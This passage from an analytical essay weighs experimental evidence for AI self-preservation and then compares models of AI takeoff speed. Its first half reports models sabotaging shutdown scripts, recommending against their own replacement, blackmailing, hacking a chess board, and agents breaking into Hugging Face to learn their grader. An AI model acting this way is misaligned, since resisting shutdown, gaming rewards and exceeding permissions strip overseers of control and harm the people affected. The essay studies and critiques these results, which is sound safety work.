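Palisade tested this in October 2025 by stating more firmly that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but did not disappear in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time. Models also resisted more when the researchers told them that they would never run again. An agent whose only goal was to finish its maths problems should be indifferent to what happens afterwards, so a drive to finish the task does not easily explain this result on its own. But "you will never run again" is also the most dramatic line in the experiment, and someone who favours role-play or imitation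 as the explanation would have predicted the same increase. ScienceAlert reported that Palisade's engineers thought a drive to complete the assigned task was a likelier mechanism than a will to survive.

The Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the environment and changed one thing at a time, mainly testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if, immediately after the warning, it requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

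| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. At the 95 percent confidence level, zero failures in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

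The 7 percent in the first row is Gemini's pass rate under the strict definition, which failed a model even for trying to save its results or hand in its answers early. An employee might do the same if the office were about to lose power, so the other 93 percent of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its figure of 79 runs in 100 for o3 isn't comparable.

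The researchers also read what the model wrote before acting. In 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without a warning, this text included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89 percent in the non-compliant runs with a warning, though there were fewer of these. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice says that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably conclude that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

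The last row of the table is the most informative because it covers the condition where staying on is no longer useful but the original instructions are unchanged. If the models had a general tendency to survive, we would expect at least occasional resistance, but the researchers observed none in 2,000 runs across the three models. Such a tendency, if these models have one, must be too weak to show in this situation. The researchers likewise don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they say instructions affect behaviour so strongly that this environment is a poor place to measure one.

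Palisade had also published an earlier follow-up while the Google DeepMind researchers were preparing their post, and found that clearer instructions did not completely eliminate resistance. When the researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment, the instructions worked less well than the researchers' own wording, which had nearly the same meaning and brought resistance to zero. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. An instruction can be phrased in many ways, and finding one that suppresses a behaviour shows that the behaviour is easy to suppress in that setting, which is a weaker claim than that the model was merely confused.

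A commenter pressed this objection, arguing that the model recognises that staying on would help with its goal but gives explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers disagreed. He granted that the results are consistent with narrow instrumental convergence, but he thought that this and instruction-following fully explain the observations, and he no longer counted the case as evidence for the general version. The commenter replied that he had only meant the narrow version. He argued that an agent that works out afresh in each session that survival is useful will behave much like one with a lasting drive to survive, and he expected such reasoning in models to become stronger as developers train them on longer tasks.

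They also disagreed about whether instructions can prevent such behavior. The researcher thought that if developers can state a limit in ordinary language and the model follows it, the worst outcomes become fairly easy to avoid. The commenter expected each instruction to block one harmful means and leave others open. He predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, because the user's intent is unclear in such a strange situation.

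Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a capable agent with a settled goal has some reason to weaken people's power to override it. He concedes that this shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't amount to a prediction. He also calls it an open question whether trained systems internally represent shutdown as something to avoid. The maths tests measure the incentive only when it conflicts with instructions, and in those cases the models usually followed the instructions.

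### Reversing the roles

Earlier studies, such as He and colleagues' *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), placed models in situations where they had to choose between benefiting people and benefiting themselves. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's recommendation changes with its role. The researchers give a model benchmark scores for two AI systems, an old one in use and a new one that is slightly better on average, and ask whether to switch. The model answers once as the old system, which would be replaced, and once as the new system. The scores are the same both times, so an impartial judge should give the same recommendation.

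The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when cast as the old system but switching when cast as the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40 percent. Grok-4-fast without reasoning reached 77.7 percent, GPT-5.2 61.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5 percent. Models cast as the old system cited switching costs and operational risks that appeared nowhere in the prompt, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when cast as the new one.

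The lean towards the assigned role seems to be real, even though the lower rates look unimpressive beside the 25 percent that a model answering at random would score. Random answers would produce the opposite reversal, in which the model recommends against itself in both roles, just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that the opposite reversal was extremely rare.

It is less clear that this is self-preservation, because a model given a role in its prompt may treat advocacy as part of the job, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this with a control in which the model judges the two systems as an outsider. The models' answers as the new system were close to their answers as an outsider, while their answers as the old system departed from them, especially in the models with the highest rates. If models were only arguing for their assigned side, we might expect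 their answers in both roles to depart from the neutral ones. A better control would give the model the role of an advocate with nothing at stake, such as a salesperson for the old system. If it defended the old system just as stubbornly in that role, self-preservation would explain little of the behavior.

Even if the bias is real self-preservation, it fits the theory of instrumental convergence poorly. The new system does the same job better, so an agent that wanted only to get the job done should welcome its replacement. Bostrom similarly noted that software able to copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. Refusing a better successor makes sense for an agent that values its survival for its own sake, or for one that is playing a role.

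The effect of reasoning suggests the same conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the rate was 85.6 percent with reasoning off and 41.6 percent with it on. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at the highest. If models resisted replacement because they had worked out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should have increased the rate. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may instead be more likely to notice the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. When they told Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, the reasoning version's rate dropped from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, but its baseline varied by almost 15 points between runs, so the drop may be noise.

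Clear instructions again had a large effect. Telling the version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. With the same instruction, the reasoning version's rate fell to 3.2 percent. The remaining 32.1 percent is harder to attribute to ambiguous instructions, though a weaker model may follow instructions less reliably.

A low rate isn't always a good sign either. In a version that used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. It may have been consistent because it defers to everyone, in which case its 3.5 percent rate is a poor measure of how it weighs evidence.

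Other recent tests leave more room for role-play. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) presents a "scenario simulation" with two choices. It asks for the thoughts the model would show to users and for "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever see. Asking for secret thoughts practically invites the model to play a character with something to hide. A second model then checks both sets of thoughts, and the test counts self-preservation if either set ends in a decision to preserve the AI.

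Researchers at the University of California studied models that acted to protect other models, which they call peer preservation. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested that the models may be following patterns in human data, where people often protect relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Instrumental convergence could explain the behaviour if the other model were useful for the task. Otherwise it predicts indifference. If models still protected a plainly useless model in an experiment, that would favour imitation over instrumental convergence.

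### Texts about dangerous AI

The training data of modern models include novels about murderous computers and the literature on instrumental convergence, such as Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off. A model trained on these texts may resist shutdown because the texts describe AI systems doing so. Its behaviour would then be partly a product of the theory, so an assessor can't treat it as independent evidence for that theory.

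Anthropic now gives this explanation for its own result. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they believe the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". They then tried to counter it by training on different texts. According to Anthropic, these include fictional stories, documents that mimic ordinary training data, and documents that discuss who Claude is. In Chin's account of the study, which appeared in May 2026, training on AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Later Claude models rarely or never resort to blackmail in the original test.

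This shows that texts can reduce the behaviour, but not that texts caused it. Stories about well-behaved AI might work equally well against a habit that had another cause, such as rewards for finishing tasks by any means. Chin adds that Anthropic's researchers continued to find other harmful behaviour in tests of agents working alone, including secretly tampering with code and helping with fraud. He infers that the same underlying motive produces these behaviours too. That is possible, but the four behaviours he lists have little to do with survival and could equally have separate causes.

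*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in the opposite direction, in which researchers trained a model on single answers that present its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, the answer to "Are you alive?" denies that the model is biologically alive, then explains why it matters that it keeps running. Another model then talked with the trained one for up to eight turns in new situations, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one situation, the trained model worked for a university help desk during a change of computer accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that it remain available throughout the change. The judge scored this conversation 8, as clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

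So a model can apply a lesson about self-preservation from texts to situations they don't mention, as the imitation explanation requires. But those texts were answers in the model's own voice, written to teach that lesson. A novel about a rebellious computer is one text among billions and makes no claim about the model trained on it, so its influence could be far weaker. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without stories and essays about AI that resists control, and put both through the maths test with a dull shutdown notice. If only the model that had seen the stories resisted, imitation would be the better explanation. If both resisted, that would strongly favour something like instrumental reasoning, provided the filtering had removed the stories and essays from the other model's data.

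How developers train models also matters. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that the classic argument treats an AI's goals as if they were chosen at random, whereas language models learned mainly by imitating people and picked up vaguely human goals. It adds that newer reasoning models go through a second training phase that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers, and that this might push them back towards the single-minded behaviour described in the classic argument. Palisade offered a similar account of o3. A model rewarded for solving maths and coding problems may learn to get around whatever stands in the way, including an instruction.

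If this account is right, more training of this kind should produce more resistance even if the texts stay the same, an effect not expected from imitation. The evidence so far is mixed. The heavily trained o3 resisted far more than the Claude and Gemini models in Palisade's first tests, but these models differ in many other ways. In the role-reversal test, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had less than half the rate of the non-reasoning version. But shutdown got in the way of a task only in the maths test, so that is where training to overcome obstacles should have an effect.

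### Lessons from apes, and the answers to them

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many scientists thought she had combined two words into a new one. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, and Terrace discovered that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing.

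Critics of research on scheming, which includes most of the work on self-preservation, say that it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes results in exaggerated terms. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. But a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model, which couldn't browse the web.

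The criticism about controls applies most directly to instrumental convergence. Researchers who had models play chess against a strong program reported that some of the models "hacked" the game. That description seems fair for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it may just have played badly.

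Summerfield and colleagues also propose a control for the shutdown tests. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better may go back and forth between them. That would be formally the same as going back and forth between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would consider it dangerous to humanity. The comparison is a good one and serves the same purpose as the log file example. If models waver equally over desserts and shutdowns, the shutdown results are evidence of muddled instructions. That explanation fails if models resist much more when shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. The Google DeepMind team's condition with shutdown after the task didn't test this, because it removed the conflict.

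Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that a contrived scenario is a poor way to estimate how often a model will blackmail people in practice, but a good way to refute a claim that it never will. For that purpose, one clear failure is enough and a control adds little. This reply is sound, but they can't then use the result as evidence for instrumental convergence, because a failure found this way can have any cause. The number of scenarios they tried first also matters, since a behaviour that appears in the second set-up is more informative than one that takes hundreds of attempts to find.

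Summerfield and colleagues object to words like "wants" and "knows", comparing a model to an actor whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't reveal what he would do at home. But a deployed model plays the helpful assistant nearly all of the time, and users deal with that character. If it would resist shutdown in a realistic situation, they have a problem whether or not there is a different "actor" underneath. Experimenters can still use the analogy by checking whether the behaviour persists when the model is given a different part.

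Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to grade this evidence systematically in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last criterion. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They acknowledge that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and that the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

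They also point out that researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous behaviour responsibly.

### Behaviour that nobody set out to provoke

Incidents can supply some of the realism that experiments lack. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on its investigation of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand the mechanism that graded their performance.

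The incident best fits reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Knowing how a scorer works is valuable to an agent that is being scored but of little use to anyone else. We would expect an agent pursuing general power to value access it could use after the evaluation ended. The incident also fits narrow task completion if the agents took a high score to be their task. It is still relevant to instrumental convergence, because breaking into another organisation's computers is a way of acquiring resources, and the agents did it as a means to another goal. It therefore supports the claim that agents will use harmful means to achieve narrow goals, but it doesn't particularly support the claim that they tend to preserve themselves.

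The UK AI Security Institute also reported in August 2026 that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Runs are the better unit to count, because an agent that oversteps its permission once may well do so again in the same run. About 8 percent of runs were affected, and if the runs were comparable and independent, the true rate was probably between 5 and 14 percent. An action was "unsanctioned" if nobody had permitted it, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. An action that helped to finish the assigned job would fit narrow task completion, and one that raised a score without doing the job would fit reward hacking. An assessor could count any of the 19 as a pursuit of general power only after finding that the agent had gained access or resources that neither the job nor the score required.

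## Fast takeoff models and the observations they imply

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include a rate of improvement. Machines that design better machines might take a week or a century to produce each generation, and each generation might take longer than the last. To predict the pace, a modeller needs an equation that relates progress in AI software to the research that goes into it.

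### Software that does its own research

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let R stand for all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and measure both from a starting value of 1. A simple assumption is

A = R^r,

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling cumulative research makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient.

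While people do the research, R grows about as fast as companies hire. If R doubles every two years and r is 1.2, A doubles every 20 months. But A would also double every 20 months if r were 0.8 and R doubled every 16 months. A steady exponential trend in software therefore doesn't show whether r is above 1 unless someone also measures the research effort behind it.

Now suppose that AI takes over all of the research while the number of chips stays fixed. This is the model's antecedent. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice the research effort each month. The next doubling also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

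2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the next doubling needs twice the research and has twice the workforce, so it takes equally long. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. With a first doubling of 12 months, the durations in months are:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 63 |
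| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 31 |

If r stayed at 2 forever, the software would go through infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. At r = 1.2 this would take about nine years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so eventually r must fall or another input must run short. Anyone who uses the equation should say how many doublings they expect it to cover.

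The first two doublings are a poor test of whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. The second doubling should take 0.89 times as long as the first if r is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8. Suppose that researchers can measure each duration to within about 20 percent (one standard error). The error in the ratio is then about 28 percent, roughly as large as the difference between the two predictions. Even if the measured ratio were exactly 0.89, the Bayes factor in favour of r = 1.2 would be only about 1.7, which would raise someone's probability for r = 1.2 from 50 to 63 percent.

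Comparing the fourth doubling with the first would give a factor of about 100. But if r is 1.2, the fourth doubling ends more than three years after AI takes over the research, and by then the software is 16 times as efficient. Decisive evidence of acceleration would come only after much of the acceleration had happened, so it's worth looking for ways to estimate r earlier.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

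In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson expected more gradual change. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later restated the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

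He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. (k is not the same as r. A reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which is what the software model does at r = 1.)

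Yudkowsky described several positions in these terms. On the most pessimistic of them, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). For example, with base-2 logarithms, 1,024 units of work would yield 10. Reinvesting those 10 would raise the yield to 10.014, and further rounds would change almost nothing.

He attributed a second position to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. AI progress comes mainly from the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI systems take on more of the economy's work. Though the speedup is gradual, Hanson did expect the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year.

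Yudkowsky thought that an AI could get far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this summary incredibly oversimplified. He also argued that people were never able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

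The argument about reinvestment gives a reason to expect a feedback loop in which better software does more research, but it doesn't show that r is greater than 1. A feedback loop with r = 0.8 still slows down. The argument about evolution is relevant to returns, but natural selection searches so differently from engineers that it can give only a weak estimate of r.

Both men allowed for a world economy that doubles within months, so seeing one would not settle their disagreement. The most advanced project's lead over its competitors would be more informative. If that project's AI improves itself mostly by its own efforts, the lead should widen as the AI does more of the research, whereas competitors should stay close if progress comes from the wider economy. Yudkowsky wanted each side to state formally which assumptions history could refute, and the later models partly do this.

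### Christiano's test

The word "fast" causes much confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom used "fast" for a takeoff that lasts minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years and "slow" for decades or centuries. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a "slow" takeoff, but he meant one that Bostrom would probably have called moderate.

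Christiano calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. If annual growth is 3, 10, 20, 35, 60 and 100 percent in successive years, output nearly triples over the four years before the last one, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 3, 3, 10 and 100 percent, output rises by only a fifth in the four years before it doubles, so the takeoff is fast.

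He expected a slow takeoff mainly because people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something first. He expected AI that can raise output by half to arrive years before AI that can double it in a year. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore means that AI has large effects on the world earlier, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

A comment quoted with *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows how to look for this in advance. In its example, AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. When AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output, the total doubles within a year, from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 percent of human output, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2. A little human growth makes that a full four-year doubling, so the takeoff just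 counts as slow.

If AI output quadruples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 50 to 200 percent of human output. Total output rises by only half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. On these assumptions, whether the takeoff is fast depends on whether AI output more than triples each year. Statisticians could measure that growth rate while AI is still a small part of the economy, but they would have to assume that the rate doesn't change later. The commenter had raised their probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

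World output is a clear measure, but it responds slowly to advances in AI. A government or company might restrict the most capable systems to research or military use, and an AI system might gain decisive influence before much of its work was sold. Christiano's test would then indicate a fast takeoff, or never resolve, even though AI had been advancing steadily inside laboratories.

### From partial to full automation

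Tom Davidson avoids this problem by measuring what AI could do. In a 2023 report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. His model has two main parts. One is the gap between the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to train the first kind of AI and that needed to train the second. The other is how quickly developers cross that gap, given more spending, better chips and better software.

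Progress speeds up along the way because partly automated research is already faster. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, so that crossing it would take four years. If automation multiplies the pace by 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 in the four successive tenfold stages, they take 12, 8, 4 and 1.2 months, or about two years in all. These multipliers are invented, but they follow the pattern the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, in which the early stages take slightly less time than one would expect and the late stages much less. An observer who had watched only the first two stages would probably underestimate how fast the later ones would go.

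Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson tentatively gave a probability of about 25 percent to a takeoff of under a year and 50 percent to one of under three years. These figures measure takeoff from the point when AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks. He expected a slower takeoff when measuring from 20 percent of AI research instead, because he thought AI would reach that point earlier, automating AI research before the rest of the economy. Two people can therefore report different takeoff speeds for the same history if they measure from different starting points.

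Other models leave out hardware and spending to study software alone. In 2025 Eth and Davidson argued that fully automated AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, and focused on estimating r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, added three quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the effective limits of software, and the diminishing returns to having more researchers work in parallel.

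A large initial speed-up can make progress fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose that software efficiency used to double every 12 months, and that handing the research to AI makes progress four times as fast. If r is 0.8, the next four doublings take 3.0, 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 months, so software becomes 16 times as efficient in 16 months instead of four years. An assessor who looked only for acceleration would conclude that there had been no explosion, though the slowdown might not reassure people living through it.

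If software efficiency can double only three more times before reaching its limit, a high r gets it there sooner but doesn't raise the limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the speed of an explosion and its final size as separate questions, which need separate tests.

### Shortages of computing power

Researchers also have to try out their ideas, and for AI this means running experiments on chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the growth of software efficiency as

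rate of change of A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ is a scaling constant, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the cognitive labour of people and AI systems. F combines K and L into effective research effort. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects the waste when many researchers work at once.

If labour can easily replace compute and AI supplies the labour, growth is explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as the earlier condition that r is greater than 1, with r = λ/(1 − φ). But the acceleration depends on λ as well as r. If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when no effort is wasted (λ = 1), and 0.84 times as long when λ = 0.5. In the second case, an assessor who ignored the waste would infer an r of about 1.3.

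Everything changes if labour can't replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight in F, that the number of chips is fixed, and that AI multiplies the amount of labour. Effective research effort then rises by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
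| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At σ = 0.5, even a billion extra researchers could not more than double the effort, because they would spend their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu show that whenever σ is below 1, explosive growth requires φ to be greater than 1. They find that implausible because it would mean a team of human researchers of constant size could cause an explosion. At σ = 1 with equal weights, an explosion is possible, but r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict acceleration.

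One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, is based on how companies behave. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards computing power, the two are good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

However, the largest models also grew enormously in this period, and researchers may need experiments at close to that scale. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

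So the same 27 observations, one per company per year from four companies, support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

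Neither number seems reliable enough to use in a forecast. It would be better for a company to run a direct experiment, giving groups of 10 and 100 AI research agents the same task and the same number of chips and comparing their progress. The second version of the model assumes that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments, so the result might change over time if AI becomes better at this. If AI researchers could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, the same chips would support ten times as many experiments.

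More recent models add other inputs that can run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has separate terms for human labour, data, and the compute used for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. A shortage of any of them can weaken the link between better AI and faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides progress into two kinds. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more AI research, while gains in capability reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, even a huge number of AI researchers can't make up for a task that none of them can perform. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results aren't evidence that those shortages don't matter.

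### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects a stronger claim than r > 1, namely that the intelligence of self-improving AI will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. To show how strong this claim can be, he cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold gain just before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18. Those figures correspond to an r of about 4.5 in the simple software equation.

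Thorstad's main complaint is that rapid growth rarely lasts. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The equation for r > 1 has the same mathematical form, so a good fit to a few years of data wouldn't justify extending it far. Thorstad makes a similar point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing as an example. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

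He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years (Moore's law) only because research effort increased hugely.

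Defenders can accept all of this, because r already accounts for it. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, and progress still accelerates if AI supplies the research effort. The chip example helps their case. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace doubled about four times, which implies an r of roughly 5. If chips had been able to design their successors and nothing else had run short, progress would have sped up dramatically. But chips also need factories, energy and materials, and Thorstad's better objection is that such things do run short.

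He borrows an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Whitfill and Wu's model supports his point, since when σ is below 1, a bottleneck stops the explosion even if r is fairly high. But such a bottleneck only limits how fast research can become, and research could still reach that limit quickly. Two years of research at ten times the old speed would produce as much progress as twenty years at the old speed, unless ideas became harder to find in the meantime.

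Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess and Go, the linear result depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Elo ratings are roughly logarithmic, so a constant gain in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor. In any case, the software models require twice as many copies to do about twice as much research, not an AI to become twice as intelligent when A doubles.

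A commenter challenged that assumption after the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini posted *Rebooting the singularity*, which he and Davidson wrote in reply to the critics. The commenter objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, who would bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots. Researchers could investigate this by comparing many copies of one AI system with a mixed group of equally capable systems on the same research problem.

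Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

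Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has justified extending the growth equation over the ten or so doublings needed for a thousandfold increase. His arguments are much weaker against the possibility of three or four fast doublings, which would already give people little time to respond.

### What to look for

Several of the models make the same predictions about the early stages, so an early sign usually supports more than one of them. For example, faster progress after AI takes over the research is compatible with any value of r.

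| Model | Antecedent | Early sign | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion with r above 1 (Eth and Davidson) | AI does nearly all AI research | Software doubles in less and less time while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same | Doubling times lengthen over several doublings, although software is far from its limits |
| Yudkowsky | An AI can improve its own algorithms without new hardware | One project's lead widens as its AI does more of the research | Several projects automate their research and stay close together |
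| Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky describes it | AI does a growing share of the economy's cognitive work | Growth rises gradually across many companies and countries | One project outgrows everyone else within months |
| Slow takeoff (Christiano) | AI becomes capable enough to double world output in a year | AI output grows by less than a factor of three a year as it becomes a noticeable part of the economy | Output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling |
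| Davidson's compute-centric model | AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks | Effective compute grows faster as AI does more of the research | AI does most of the research and effective compute grows no faster |
| Large initial speed-up (Davidson and Houlden) | AI takes over AI research | Software progress jumps soon after the handover | AI does the work, but the pace hardly changes |
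| Compute bottleneck with σ below 1 (Whitfill and Wu) | Research labour grows much faster than research compute | Extra AI researchers add little because they are waiting for chips | A hundred times the labour on the same chips makes research many times faster |
| Human-only tasks (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | People still have to do some of the research | Research speeds up mainly when AI learns to do new tasks | Cheaper copies alone keep accelerating research while people's share of the tasks stays the same |
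| Scepticism about sustained growth (Thorstad) | AI improves itself over many rounds | The research needed for each gain rises faster than the AI workforce | Doubling times keep shortening over ten or more doublings |

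## Checking takeoff models against measurements of AI progress

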